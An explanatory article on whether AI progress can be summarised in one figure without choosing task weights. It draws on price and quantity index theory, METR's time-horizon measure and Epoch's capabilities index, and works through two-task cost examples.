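# Can AI progress be measured without deciding which tasks matter?

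## What it would mean to measure AI progress without asking which tasks matter

Progress in artificial intelligence is improvement over time in what AI systems can do and in how cheaply they do it. Researchers, companies and governments often report it as one figure, such as a score on a scale or a yearly rate of growth. Every such figure combines gains on many separate tasks, and the gains are seldom equal. Economists faced the same problem in measuring the cost of living, because the prices of bread and televisions change at different rates. They usually weight each good by how much people spend on it. People who build measures of AI progress disagree about whether they need similar weights or can leave out what people want, use and pay for.

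Suppose AI systems are used for two tasks, writing a piece of working code and answering a legal question. With an older system, A, completing either task costs $1. With a newer system, B, the coding task costs $0.10 and the legal answer costs $0.80. That is 10-fold progress on coding and 1.25-fold progress on legal answers, but it is hard to say how much better B is overall.

A *capability profile* is the list of how well, or how cheaply, a system does each of many tasks. In the two-task example, A's profile is ($1, $1) and B's is ($0.10, $0.80). An *index* is a rule that turns two profiles into one number for how much better the second is. Real profiles are longer and messier, and some of their entries have no finite cost. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out that the spending needed to reach a given score is a number only if the system can reach that score. It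 sees some reason to believe that new models often reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price.

An index needs *task weights*, which set how much a gain on each task counts. Suppose a customer buys one legal answer for every coding task. The pair costs $2 with A and $0.90 with B, a 2.2-fold gain. A software firm that buys nine coding tasks for every legal answer sees a $10 bill fall to $1.70, a 5.9-fold gain. A law office that buys nine legal answers for every coding task sees a $10 bill fall to $7.30, a gain of just under 1.4-fold. All three face the same systems and prices but differ in their *demand*, which is how much people want, use or pay for each task. Demand changes with prices, incomes and tastes.

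Each of those three figures comes from a *price index*, which measures the change in the cost of a fixed bundle of tasks. A *quantity index* holds prices fixed and measures the change in the amount of task output that people obtain. Suppose the one-for-one customer has $10 and uses A to buy five legal answers and five coding tasks. With B, the customer buys five legal answers for $4 and 60 coding tasks for $6. At A's prices, the old purchases were worth $10 and the new ones are worth $65, so output rose 6.5-fold. At B's prices, output rose only 2.2-fold.

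Evaluators of AI seldom have prices like these. They mostly have *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best systems score so close to the top that the scores no longer separate them. Some evaluators look instead at the *base model*, the model a developer has after pretraining, when a network learns to predict text from a very large body of data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), describes the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, among other things.

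### Weak and strong independence

A measure can be independent of demand in two senses, and much of the argument over AI indices depends on which one a person means. *Weak independence* means the index formula uses no demand data. *Strong independence* means that every possible pattern of demand would give the same answer as the index. Both terms are original to this reference.

Weak independence is easy to achieve. The geometric mean of the two gains in the example is 3.5-fold and the arithmetic mean is 5.6-fold, and neither calculation requires demand data such as surveys or invoices. But both formulas treat coding and legal answers as equals, which is itself a choice of weights, and somebody had to choose those two tasks.

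Strong independence is much harder to achieve. In the example, a customer who buys only code gains 10-fold, one who buys only legal answers gains 1.25-fold, and customers who buy both fall somewhere in between, so no single figure describes the gain for all of them. One figure would be enough if both costs had fallen by the same factor, which is called neutral progress. METR similarly argues that if each new generation of whole systems cut the cost of reaching every score by the same proportion, that proportion would be enough to summarize ability. Evidence that new models gain most at high levels of spending gives us reason to doubt that this condition holds.

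The ranking of the two systems, however, does not depend on the proportions of the tasks. B is cheaper than A at both, so every customer does better with B. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* gives the general case. A user who can consistently rank every combination of performance and cost can reduce them to one measure. Without such a user, we can still ask whether an advance expands the Pareto frontier, the set of combinations where improving one dimension means worsening another.

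METR tentatively suggests that the most common benchmark score, the share of tasks passed, could be a sufficient summary under either of two conditions. One is that every task is equally valuable, which is a claim about demand. The other is that the tasks have the same order of difficulty for all systems. In that case, a system that passes 60 of 100 tasks passes every task that a system with 50 passes, plus ten more, so no pattern of demand can reverse their ranking. The value of the ten extra tasks still depends on who wants them, so this condition determines which system is better but not by how much.

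### Ahead, by how much, and faster

People use an index to claim that one AI system is ahead of another, that it is ahead by a certain amount, or that progress has sped up. The first claim needs only an ordinal scale, which ranks the systems. The second needs something like an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal amounts. The third compares two such amounts from different periods, so a step must also mean the same amount in both periods.

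Suppose a third system, C, does the coding task for $0.05 and the legal answer for $0.20, and every customer is correctly informed about all three systems and prefers C to B and B to A. For a customer who buys only code, the gains were 10-fold and then 2-fold, so progress has slowed sharply. For a customer who buys only legal answers, they were 1.25-fold and then 4-fold, so progress has sped up. If an analyst multiplies the gains together with a fixed weight on each task, overall progress has slowed if coding gets more than about 42% of the weight and sped up if it gets less.

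Disputes about actual models can take the same form. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little evidence to set an upper limit on the estimate. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the model was better than its predecessors, but that it was hard to say how much better, so the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact.

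Harder tasks could narrow that interval, but they would not solve the problem with the unit raised in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If capability grows in proportion to hours of time horizon, then the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all the progress before Opus 4.5. Anyone who finds that absurd has to reject the idea that each extra hour adds the same amount of capability, and then say what an equal amount would be.

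The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale that the research institute Epoch AI fits to the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over the most recent two years as over the two before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. For this to be a finding about AI and not just the scale, a point on the ECI must represent the same amount of capability at the start and end of the period. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), says that no single number cleanly captures what a model can do, and uses one mainly for simplicity.

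### Why people want a measure that does not move with demand

Forecasting is one reason to want such a measure. A forecaster needs a long series to extend, and a series that depends on demand can change when the technology doesn't. If the law office in the example takes up software and begins to buy mostly code, its measured gain from A to B climbs from 1.4-fold towards 5.9-fold, although neither system has changed. A forecaster who extended that series would be predicting the office's purchases along with the technology. METR sees a related advantage in measures based on human effort, because evaluators could predict a model's performance on an untested task if its human-equivalent time horizon were stable across tasks.

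Benchmarks also make long-term progress hard to track. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* observes that models saturate a test soon after it appears, someone writes a harder one, and the scores on the two are not comparable. This leaves no basis for a long-term trend and makes it hard to compare models that are years apart. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* says it would make little sense to run GPT-2 and GPT-3 on most modern benchmarks, and that models had largely saturated the tests from that earlier period by around GPT-4. Epoch built the ECI partly to get around this problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists among its benefits comparing models that never took the same benchmark and detecting changes in the pace of progress over longer spans.

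A measure of capability alone would also help people find out what they disagree about. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, the economist Cunningham (2025) noted that the field has no standard way of defining AI capabilities, and that people instead talk about "strong AI", "transformative AI" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Cunningham thought the time horizon was probably the best concrete metric, because people can then ask what happens when AI can do a one-month task. Cunningham arranges the evidence in layers, with capability at the top, followed by AI's effect on productivity, its adoption, how people use it, and finally wages and hiring.

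Forecasts of economic growth show the problem with mixing AI's abilities and their economic effects in one measure. By Cunningham's account, Daron Acemoglu put AI's economic impact at 0.06% a year, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put it at 1%. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh forecast that GDP would triple over 15 years, and in Epoch's GATE model, world output grows 10-fold by the time of full automation in 2034. The two low forecasts in effect assume that AI will get no better than it already is. So the low and high forecasts differ partly over what AI will be able to do and partly over how a given level of ability affects an economy. A measure of ability that already includes spending can't separate these two differences.

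The newest reason to measure progress this way is to limit AI development. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a concrete milestone. Such limits have to hold regardless of what customers are buying. The proposal's main measure is log-perplexity, or *pretraining loss*, which is a base model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) of text held out from training. Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, but expects it to matter because progress on it brings new capabilities. In reply, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

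### Why others think the wish mistaken

Some economists think demand is what a measure of AI progress should capture. In *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), Tyler Cowen objected that evaluators seek out hard problems, such as those of the International Math Olympiad, while most users want help with homework, travel plans, recipes and ordinary legal questions. He would weight progress by the time people spend on each use or, better, by what they would pay for it.

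The same gain in capability can raise output by very different amounts, depending on how well the faster tasks can replace others. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, considers a person who becomes five times as fast at tasks that fill 10% of the working day. If those tasks and the rest of the job are useful only in fixed proportions, total output rises by 8.7%. If the faster tasks can fully replace the others, the person switches to them entirely and output rises by 400%.

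Cunningham's other illustration is a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. If we weight the price cut by old spending, a household that spent almost nothing on gold gains almost nothing. But suppose the household then starts spending 1% of its income on things made of gold. Those purchases would have cost its whole income at the old price, so if we weight by new spending, the invention has doubled what the household can afford. Working out what the invention is worth therefore requires knowing how people respond to the new price, which can't be worked out from the properties of the machine.

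AI tools may also keep improving long after buyers stop caring about the improvements. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) makes this point about hedonic adjustment, the correction statisticians make to prices when quality improves. The correction tracks changes in what producers make and does not directly measure the value buyers place on them. Extra speed and power in an AI tool may be worth a good deal up to some point and less beyond it. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* goes further and argues that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If so, even a well-designed measure of capability alone would be a poor warning sign.

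### Five views

Some people hold that AI has one general ability and would measure it with a single scale fitted to benchmark scores. They point to how closely those scores are correlated. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes a high correlation even across nominally different domains. Advocates of prediction loss would track how well base models predict text, because they think other capabilities grow out of that one. A third group would measure AI by how long a person would need for the tasks a model can do, or by how much money the model saves. Advocates of demand weights would count each gain in proportion to how much people use or pay for the task. Others think no single number will do, because gains on different tasks share no natural unit.

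## What the theory of price and quantity indices proves

Economists have long combined unequal price changes into one figure. The economist Erwin Diewert (2026), in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes*, calls Joseph Lowe the father of the consumer price index because in 1823 Lowe worked out many of the practical details of tracking the cost of a fixed basket of goods. Six international bodies now share a reference work on the subject, the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025). The theory applies to AI wherever a task has a cost and stays the same from one system to the next.

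Diewert sorts the methods into four families. Basket methods track the cost of a fixed shopping list. Stochastic methods average the price changes of separate goods, treating each as a noisy measurement of one underlying change. Axiomatic methods specify the properties a good index should have, then identify formulas that satisfy them. Economic methods measure how much a buyer with given preferences must spend to stay equally well off.

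### Three answers for one customer

Suppose the law office in the earlier example has $10 to spend. With system A it buys one coding task and nine legal answers. With system B it buys 20 coding tasks and ten legal answers.

| | Cost with A | Cost with B | Bought with A | Bought with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task | $1 | $0.10 | 1 | 20 |
| Legal answer | $1 | $0.80 | 9 | 10 |

Write p₀ and p₁ for the costs in the earlier and later period, q₀ and q₁ for the quantities the office buys, and p·q for the total cost of basket q at costs p. The *Laspeyres price index* compares what the earlier basket costs in the two periods:

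Laspeyres = p₁·q₀ / p₀·q₀ = $7.30 / $10 = 0.73

The *Paasche price index* does the same for the later basket:

Paasche = p₁·q₁ / p₀·q₁ = $10 / $30 = 0.33

So the price of AI for the law office fell by a factor of 1.4 according to the Laspeyres index and by a factor of 3 according to the Paasche index. Diewert regards the two as equally plausible and recommends their geometric mean, the *Fisher index*, which here is √(0.73 × 0.33) = 0.49. By this measure, the price roughly halved.

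The argument for the geometric mean is that it passes the time reversal test. If an index gives 0.5 for the move from A to B, it should give 2 for the move back. The Laspeyres index fails this test. It gives 0.73 from A to B. On the way back the starting basket is 20 coding tasks and ten legal answers, which costs $10 with B and $30 with A, so the index is 3. Multiplying 0.73 by 3 gives 2.19, as if prices had more than doubled, although every price is back where it started. The Fisher index passes the test, and Diewert shows that it is the only symmetric average of Laspeyres and Paasche that both passes and scales up in proportion when the two of them do.

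Quantity indices use the same formulas with p and q swapped. At A's prices, the office's output rose from $10 to $30, a factor of 3. At B's prices, it rose from $7.30 to $10, a factor of 1.4. The Fisher quantity index is again about 2. The product of the Fisher price and quantity indices always equals the ratio of new to old total spending. The office spent $10 both times, so its two indices are reciprocals.

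Each of these formulas can be written as a weighted average. The Laspeyres index weights the two cost ratios by the office's old spending shares: 10% × 0.10 + 90% × 0.80 = 0.73. The 3-fold gain from the Paasche index is the average of the two gains, weighted by the new spending shares: 20% × 10 + 80% × 1.25 = 3. The office doubled the share of its budget spent on coding, which is enough to move the measured gain from 1.4-fold to 3-fold.

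### How far the weights can move the answer

With gains of 10-fold and 1.25-fold, someone can choose weights that give any average between the two. A coding weight of about 9% gives an arithmetic mean of 2-fold, and a weight of about 43% gives 5-fold.

The choice of weights affects the average unless every task has the same gain, which is neutral progress. Moving one percentage point of weight from legal answers to coding changes the average by 0.01 × (10 − 1.25), and the change would be zero only if the two gains were equal. The same holds for any number of tasks. When one task has all the weight, the average equals that task's gain, so the average can be the same for every choice of weights only if all the gains are equal.

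Neutral progress is also sufficient, even for customers who change what they buy. If every cost falls by half, the cheapest basket that reaches any given standard of living stays the same and costs half as much. So strong independence holds for the size of a gain if and only if progress is neutral.

A measure can still come close when tasks improve by similar amounts. The overall gain always lies between the lowest and highest task gains, so an analyst could report those two numbers without knowing anything about demand. If every task had gained between 9-fold and 10-fold, most people would not care where in that range the overall gain fell. In the two-task example, the highest gain is eight times the lowest, so the range is too wide to be of much use.

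### An index of costs alone

An analyst might instead drop baskets and look for a good formula that uses only the costs. Three requirements nearly determine that formula.

*Circularity* requires the index from A to C to equal the index from A to B multiplied by the index from B to C. AI tests saturate, so a long comparison usually has to be built by *chain-linking*, or joining short comparisons that each have their own weights or tests. Without circularity, the result depends on which intermediate points are used.

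The result must also not depend on the unit in which we count a task. Adding up costs violates this requirement. It gave a 2.2-fold gain for one coding task and one legal answer, but if an analyst counts coding in half-tasks, one unit of each costs $1.50 with A and $0.85 with B, and the gain drops to 1.8-fold. The last requirement is continuity, which means that a tiny change in costs produces only a tiny change in the index.

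The derivation takes four steps:

1. Since units do not matter, choose them so that every task costs 1 with A. The index can then depend only on the cost ratios r₁, …, r_N between the two systems. Call it h(r₁, …, r_N).
2. The cost ratios from A to C are the ratios from A to B times the ratios from B to C. Circularity therefore requires h(r₁s₁, …, r_Ns_N) = h(r₁, …, r_N) × h(s₁, …, s_N).
3. Let only one task's cost change. Then h is a function of one variable with f(rs) = f(r) × f(s), and the only continuous positive functions with this property are powers, f(r) = r^a.
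4. Any change in costs is a series of changes to one task at a time. Multiplying them together gives h = r₁^a₁ × r₂^a₂ × … × r_N^a_N, with exponents that never change.

Two mild conditions make this product a geometric mean with constant weights. If the index must halve when every cost halves, the exponents add up to 1. If it must fall whenever any one cost falls, they are all positive.

The theorem goes back to Konüs and Byushgens in 1926, and *The Axiomatic or Test Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert 2021) proves a more general version. Diewert lets the index depend on the quantities people buy as well as on prices, and requires it to equal 1 whenever no price has changed. Together with circularity, that condition implies that the index can depend only on prices. Any index that chains perfectly in this setting is therefore weakly independent.

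The theorem proves that the weights must be constant, but not what they should be. Constant weights are a drawback when spending shifts. If we fix the coding weight at the law office's old spending share of 10%, the gain is 1.5-fold; at the new share of 20%, it is 1.9-fold. Diewert accepts that constant weights work well as long as spending shares stay nearly constant, but warns that they become unrepresentative when shares and prices both have strong and divergent trends. He recounts that Irving Fisher granted in 1922 that only constant weights pass the circularity test, but still rejected them because comparing 1913 with 1914 calls for different weights from comparing 1913 with 1915.

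Fisher's own index keeps its weights up to date but is not circular. System C from the earlier comparison does a coding task for $0.05 and a legal answer for $0.20. Suppose the law office spends its $10 there on 40 of each. The Fisher index then gives a 6.6-fold gain when A is compared directly with C, but a 7.0-fold gain when the comparison goes through B. A geometric mean with equal weights gives 10-fold by either route, although nobody in the example spends equal shares on the two tasks.

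A fixed basket, such as Lowe's, also chains perfectly. The theorem does not rule it out, because the basket is an extra input whose units change with those of the costs. But somebody has to choose the basket. An old basket also understates how much buyers gain as they move towards tasks that have become cheap, which economists call *substitution bias*.

### Equal weights depend on the list of tasks

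Equal weights are not a neutral choice, even when nobody can defend a particular set of weights, because the resulting index depends on how the list divides the tasks. In the two-task example, the equal-weight index is √(10 × 1.25), or 3.5-fold. Splitting coding into writing new code and fixing bugs, each with a 10-fold fall in cost, changes the index to the cube root of 10 × 10 × 1.25, or 5-fold. Splitting legal answers into contract law and employment law instead, each with a 1.25-fold fall in cost, changes it to the cube root of 10 × 1.25 × 1.25, or 2.5-fold.

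No system or customer's bill has changed. The requirement about units doesn't protect against splitting, because it concerns how much of a task counts as one unit, not how many entries the list has. Weighting tasks by spending does protect against it. If the law office spends 10% of its budget on coding, its spending on new code and bug fixes still adds up to 10% after the split, so the index doesn't change.

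Diewert's underlying objection to the equal-weight geometric mean, which statisticians call the Jevons index, is that its weights ignore the economic importance of each good. The economists Correa Walsh and John Maynard Keynes strongly criticized unweighted averages for this reason. The equal-weight arithmetic mean also fails to return to its starting point when a change is reversed. In the example, it gives 5.6-fold from A to B and 0.45-fold from B back to A, which multiply to 2.5 instead of 1.

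An analyst who uses equal weights, usually to avoid judging which tasks matter, in practice makes that judgement when drawing up the list, where readers are less likely to notice it. A list with four kinds of coding and one kind of legal work gives coding 80% of the weight without anyone having to argue that it deserves that much.

### What a buyer's preferences add

Wolfgang Eichhorn proved in 1978 that, if there is more than one good and prices and quantities can take any positive values, total spending cannot be written as a price level that depends only on prices multiplied by a quantity level that depends only on quantities. For AI, this means the price level can't depend only on what tasks cost while the output level depends only on how many tasks people get done, if the two must multiply to total spending.

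To prove this, suppose every task costs $1. Spending then equals the number of tasks, so the output level must be proportional to the sum of the quantities. Now suppose people buy exactly one of each task. By the same reasoning, the price level must be proportional to the sum of the costs. With two tasks, spending must then always equal half the product of the two sums. For the law office with system B, that is half of $0.90 × 30, or $13.50, but the office spent $10.

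The economic approach avoids Eichhorn's result by assuming that people choose quantities in response to prices, so quantities can't take arbitrary values. We can cleanly separate price from output only after making an assumption about demand.

The central idea is the *cost-of-living index*, which the Russian economist Konüs proposed in 1924. Let C(u, p) be the least a buyer must spend to reach the standard of living u at prices p. The Konüs index is C(u, p₁) / C(u, p₀), the change in the cost of that standard between the old prices p₀ and the new prices p₁. We can't observe it directly, but *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) shows how the basket formulas limit it. The old basket still provides the old standard of living, but another basket may provide it more cheaply at the new prices, so the Laspeyres index is an upper limit on the change in the cost of the old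 standard. By the same reasoning, the Paasche index is a lower limit on the change in the cost of the new standard. The law office's gain is therefore at least 1.4-fold measured at its old standard and at most 3-fold measured at its new one.

The two standards can give different answers even when tastes stay the same. Consider a firm that needs exactly nine legal answers a month and spends the rest of its $10 on code. With A it can afford one coding task, and with B it can afford 28. The old standard, one coding task and nine legal answers, cost $10 with A and costs $7.30 with B, so the gain is 1.4-fold. The new standard, 28 coding tasks and nine legal answers, would have cost $37 with A and costs $10 with B, so the gain is 3.7-fold. Both figures are correct. They differ because the firm, as it becomes better off, buys more of the task whose cost fell furthest.

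The two figures would agree if the firm had *homothetic preferences*, under which spending shares depend on prices but not on income. In that case the Konüs index is the same at every standard of living. Diewert credits this branch of the theory to Ronald Shephard and to Samuelson and Swamy's *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality* (1974). Samuelson wrote in *Unification Theorem for the Two Basic Dualities of Homothetic Demand Theory* (1972) that under this condition there exists "an unequivocal measure of real output".

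Homothetic preferences are a strong assumption, since they mean that a customer with twice the budget buys exactly twice as much of everything. Diewert notes that empirical evidence contradicts this, though it may be a fair approximation within a narrow group of goods. The assumption also removes only the effect of income, not that of tastes. A customer who buys only code and one who buys only legal answers both have homothetic preferences, but the first gains 10-fold and the second 1.25-fold. So even if every buyer of AI had homothetic preferences, one index would serve all of them only if they also had the same tastes or if progress were neutral.

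### Keeping the weights up to date

Another response to shifting demand is to update the weights continuously. The *Divisia index*, which the French economist François Divisia proposed in the 1920s, does this. At each moment its growth rate is the average of the growth rates of all the costs, weighted by spending shares at that moment:

d ln P = s₁ d ln p₁ + s₂ d ln p₂ + … + s_N d ln p_N

A Divisia index updates its weights continuously, so they are never out of date. But the total change it measures may depend on the path prices took between the start and the end. Hulten (1973) analysed this problem in *Divisia index numbers*.

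For the firm that always needs nine legal answers, the order in which prices fall has a large effect on the total gain, even when the starting and final prices are the same. If coding gets cheaper first, the firm spends only 10% of its budget on coding while the cost falls from $1 to $0.10, so the fall adds little to the index. The price of a legal answer then falls to $0.80, and the total gain is 1.5-fold. If legal answers get cheaper first, the saving frees money for code, and coding takes 28% of the budget by the time its cost starts to fall. The total gain is then 2.3-fold.

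The Divisia index does not depend on the path that prices and quantities take if buyers have the same homothetic preferences throughout, because it then equals the change in the cost of any standard of living. Otherwise, measured progress could differ between two research programmes that ended with identical systems.

Statisticians face a practical version of this problem, called *chain drift*, when they link yearly or monthly indices. *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* (2025) names it as one of the two main problems statistical agencies face when they use scanner data from shops. The other is that many products on sale in one period are missing in the next.

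Statisticians who observe purchases in only two periods can use a *superlative index*. *Exact and superlative index numbers* (Diewert, 1976) defines an index as superlative if it equals the true change in a buyer's cost of living or real consumption whenever the buyer's preferences follow a certain formula, and that formula can closely match any smooth homothetic preferences around a given point. The Fisher index qualifies because it is exact for a buyer whose satisfaction from a basket is the square root of a weighted sum of products of pairs of quantities. Statisticians can compute it from the purchases in the two periods, without estimating the buyer's preferences.

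Other superlative indices include the Törnqvist index, a geometric mean whose weights are the averages of old and new spending shares, and the Walsh index, which prices a basket made of the geometric means of old and new quantities. Diewert shows that these two and the Fisher index approximate each other closely when prices and quantities change little, so the choice among them seldom matters much. But AI costs can change a great deal between two systems. For the law office, the Fisher index gives a 2.0-fold gain, while the Törnqvist and Walsh indices both give 1.7-fold. If the office's preferences have a constant elasticity of substitution, a common assumption in economics, its purchases imply a true gain of 1.7-fold, which the Fisher index overstates.

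Superlative indices handle changing demand better than a fixed basket. But they need the purchases or spending shares for every task in both periods, while a fixed basket needs only one set of quantities. They also assume that buyers minimize their costs and have preferences of a particular form. So they don't let us measure AI progress without asking what people want.

### A measure that needs no prices

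The most promising candidate for such a measure comes from the study of production. In *The Economic Theory of Index Numbers*, Caves, Christensen and Diewert (1982) defined indices of input, output and productivity and named them after the Swedish statistician Sten Malmquist. A *Malmquist index* describes, without using prices, what a technology can produce.

The production frontier is the set of the largest combinations of tasks that a given amount of resources can produce. For any mix of tasks, such as equal numbers of coding tasks and legal answers, we can measure how far the old and new technologies can each scale up that mix with the same resources. The gain along that mix is the ratio of the new distance to the old. With $10 of resources in the two-task example, the distances are as follows.

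| Mix of coding tasks to legal answers | Most that A can do | Most that B can do | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding only | 10 | 100 | 10-fold |
| 2 to 1 | 6.7 and 3.3 | 20 and 10 | 3-fold |
| Equal numbers | 5 and 5 | 11.1 and 11.1 | 2.2-fold |
| 1 to 9 | 1 and 9 | 1.4 and 12.3 | 1.4-fold |
| Legal answers only | 10 | 12.5 | 1.25-fold |

A Malmquist index has an advantage over a price index for AI because it depends only on what a given quantity of resources, such as computing power, can produce. The price of an AI service may also reflect discounts, competition or a company's wish to win customers, and a price index would count the effects of all these as technical progress. An evaluator could in principle estimate a Malmquist index without sales records, by testing what each system achieves with a fixed amount of resources.

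The Malmquist index still needs a mix of tasks, and choosing the mix has the same role as choosing weights. The law office's 1-to-9 mix of purchases with A gives a 1.4-fold gain, the same as the Laspeyres index. Its 2-to-1 mix with B gives a 3-fold gain, the same as the Paasche index. The geometric mean of the two gains is 2.0-fold, the same as the Fisher index. The figures match exactly because each system's cost per task is constant in this example, so both frontiers are straight lines whose slopes are the relative costs. Caves and colleagues proved a similar link for translog technologies, a flexible class, showing that the Törnqvist indices of output and input equal the mean of two Malmquist indices. So an analyst with prices and quantities can sometimes recover the Malmquist result without measuring the frontier.

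Färe, Grifell‐Tatjé and colleagues (1997), in *Biased Technical Change and the Malmquist Productivity Index*, also separated the overall advance from its lopsidedness. They wrote the part of the index that reflects technical change as a magnitude multiplied by a bias, and split the bias into output and input components. For the law office, the magnitude is the 1.4-fold gain along its old mix. The output bias is 1.5, because the frontier moved further in the direction the office's purchases shifted. Together they make 2.0. With neutral progress the bias would be 1, so its distance from 1 helps to show how much the choice of mix matters.

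The input component matters too, because METR's evidence cited earlier suggests that newer AI systems gain most at high levels of spending. If so, the distance between the frontiers depends on the budget as well as the mix of tasks, and an evaluator would have to choose both.

### Tasks that were impossible before

All the formulas so far assume that every task has a cost in both periods, but AI systems often do things that earlier systems could not do at any price. Suppose B can audit a large program for security holes for $2, and A cannot do it at all. The cost with A is then infinite, and so is the gain from A to B. A geometric mean that gives this task any positive weight is also infinite. A Malmquist index has the same problem, because A cannot produce any mix that includes an audit.

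Statistical agencies routinely face a milder form of this problem. Diewert estimates that perhaps 1% to 2% of consumer products appear or disappear each month. A common solution is to calculate the index only from products that exist in both periods. In the AI example, this would leave out the audits, so an ability that no earlier system had would not count.

The economist John Hicks proposed a better solution in 1940. His method replaces the infinite cost of an audit before B existed with a finite one, the *reservation price*, which is the lowest price at which the buyer would have chosen to buy no audits. This price depends entirely on demand. Two customers who face the same pair of systems can have different reservation prices, so we can't calculate them from the two lists of costs.

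Diewert gives a formula for how much the missing product changes a Törnqvist index. The change depends on the product's share of spending in the later period, and on how far its reservation price exceeds the price it would have had if it had followed the average of the others. Suppose a customer divides spending equally among the old tasks in both periods, and spends a fifth of the later budget on audits. Leaving the audits out gives a 3.5-fold gain. Including them gives the same gain if the customer's reservation price for an audit was about $7, because a fall from $7 with A to $2 with B is about the same factor as for the other tasks. The gain is 4.4-fold at a reservation price of $70, and 7-fold at $7,000.

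Quantity indices avoid part of the difficulty because they can record zero audits for a period when nobody could buy one, even though an audit had no ordinary price then. Diewert considers this an important strength of the economist Christopher O'Donnell's approach, which builds quantity indices directly. In its simplest form, the approach weights every quantity by a constant reference price, and the resulting index also satisfies circularity. But the new task still needs a reference price. Three audits add $6 to measured output if we value them at $2 each and $150 if we value them at $50 each.

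Newly possible tasks are the hardest case for an index that doesn't use information about demand. When both systems can do every task, the overall gain lies between the smallest and largest gains on individual tasks. A new task makes the upper bound infinite, and only information about what people would pay for the task can lower it.

### What each kind of claim requires

Ranking two systems requires the fewest assumptions about which tasks matter. If the new system is cheaper at every task, as with A and B, it is better for every buyer. If even one task has become more expensive, a customer who buys only that task loses by switching. For example, a system that charges $0.10 for a coding task and $1.25 for a legal answer is better than A for most buyers but worse for anyone who buys more than 3.6 legal answers per coding task.

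That customer is worse off only if they give up A. If A remains available, they can use each system for the task it does more cheaply, so the combined frontier is no worse than before. So as long as companies keep their old systems running, we can nearly always say that the best available AI has not gone backwards, but it is harder to say that one system is ahead of another.

A single figure for the size of progress holds for everybody only if progress is neutral, meaning that every task improves by the same proportion. Otherwise, an analyst can give the range from the smallest task gain to the largest, or give one figure and state which demand it applies to. The range must leave out any new task unless someone supplies its reservation price.

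Claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down also require an interval scale, on which we can change only the zero point and the size of the unit. Suppose three systems, released a year apart, score 10, 20 and 32 on a test. The steps are 10 and 12, so progress seems to have sped up. If we replace each score by its square root, the scores become 3.2, 4.5 and 5.7 and the steps become 1.3 and 1.2, so progress seems to have slowed. Both sets of scores rank the systems in the same order, and if the test fixes only the order, we have no reason to prefer one set to the other. An interval scale rules out the square root, and changing the zero point or the unit cannot turn a speed-up into a slowdown.

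Cost has a usable unit, since halving it means the same thing at any level, but the problem with weights remains in a slightly different form. If every task improves by a larger factor in the second year than in the first, any geometric mean with constant weights will show acceleration, even if progress is far from neutral. Suppose coding improves 10-fold and then 20-fold, while legal answers improve 1.25-fold and then 4-fold. A customer whose spending shares stay the same sees progress speed up. But a customer who buys only code in the first year and only legal answers in the second sees a 10-fold gain and then a 4-fold one. For a speed-up to hold under every pattern of demand, including patterns that change between the two years, the smallest gain on any task in the second year must be larger than the largest gain in the first.

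## The case for measuring one general ability

An analyst can rank two AI systems without weighting the tasks if one system is at least as good at every task. People who think AI has one general ability expect this to be the usual case. They think a single underlying quantity accounts for most of the difference between models, so a model that does better on one test will usually do better on the others, and changing the weights will seldom change which model is ahead.

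### When every weighting gives the same ranking

The argument is simplest for tasks that a model either passes or fails. If METR's condition holds and the tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model, the better model passes every task the weaker one passes and more, so it scores higher under any positive weights.

The condition is also necessary. If each of two models passes a task that the other fails, a customer who wants only the first task and a customer who wants only the second will disagree about which model is better.

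Real models succeed at a task only some of the time, so a shared order of difficulty is not enough to rank them. Suppose one model succeeds at an easy task 90% of the time and at a hard task 10% of the time, while another succeeds 60% and 50% of the time. Both models succeed less often at the hard task, but a customer with easy tasks should choose the first model and a customer with hard tasks should choose the second. Everyone will agree on a ranking only if the better model has the higher chance of success on each task. This is guaranteed if a single number determines a model's chance of success on every task and a higher number always means a better chance.

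### A formula with one ability

*Item response theory* is a statistical approach from educational testing that usually makes this assumption. It places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale, so examiners can compare students who sat different exams. Chess ratings work in a similar way when they cover both players and puzzles. The ECI applies the idea to AI, with models as the students and whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

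expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's *slope*, which sets how quickly the score changes with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of success (the score divided by one minus the score) by e^α, whether the model is weak or strong.

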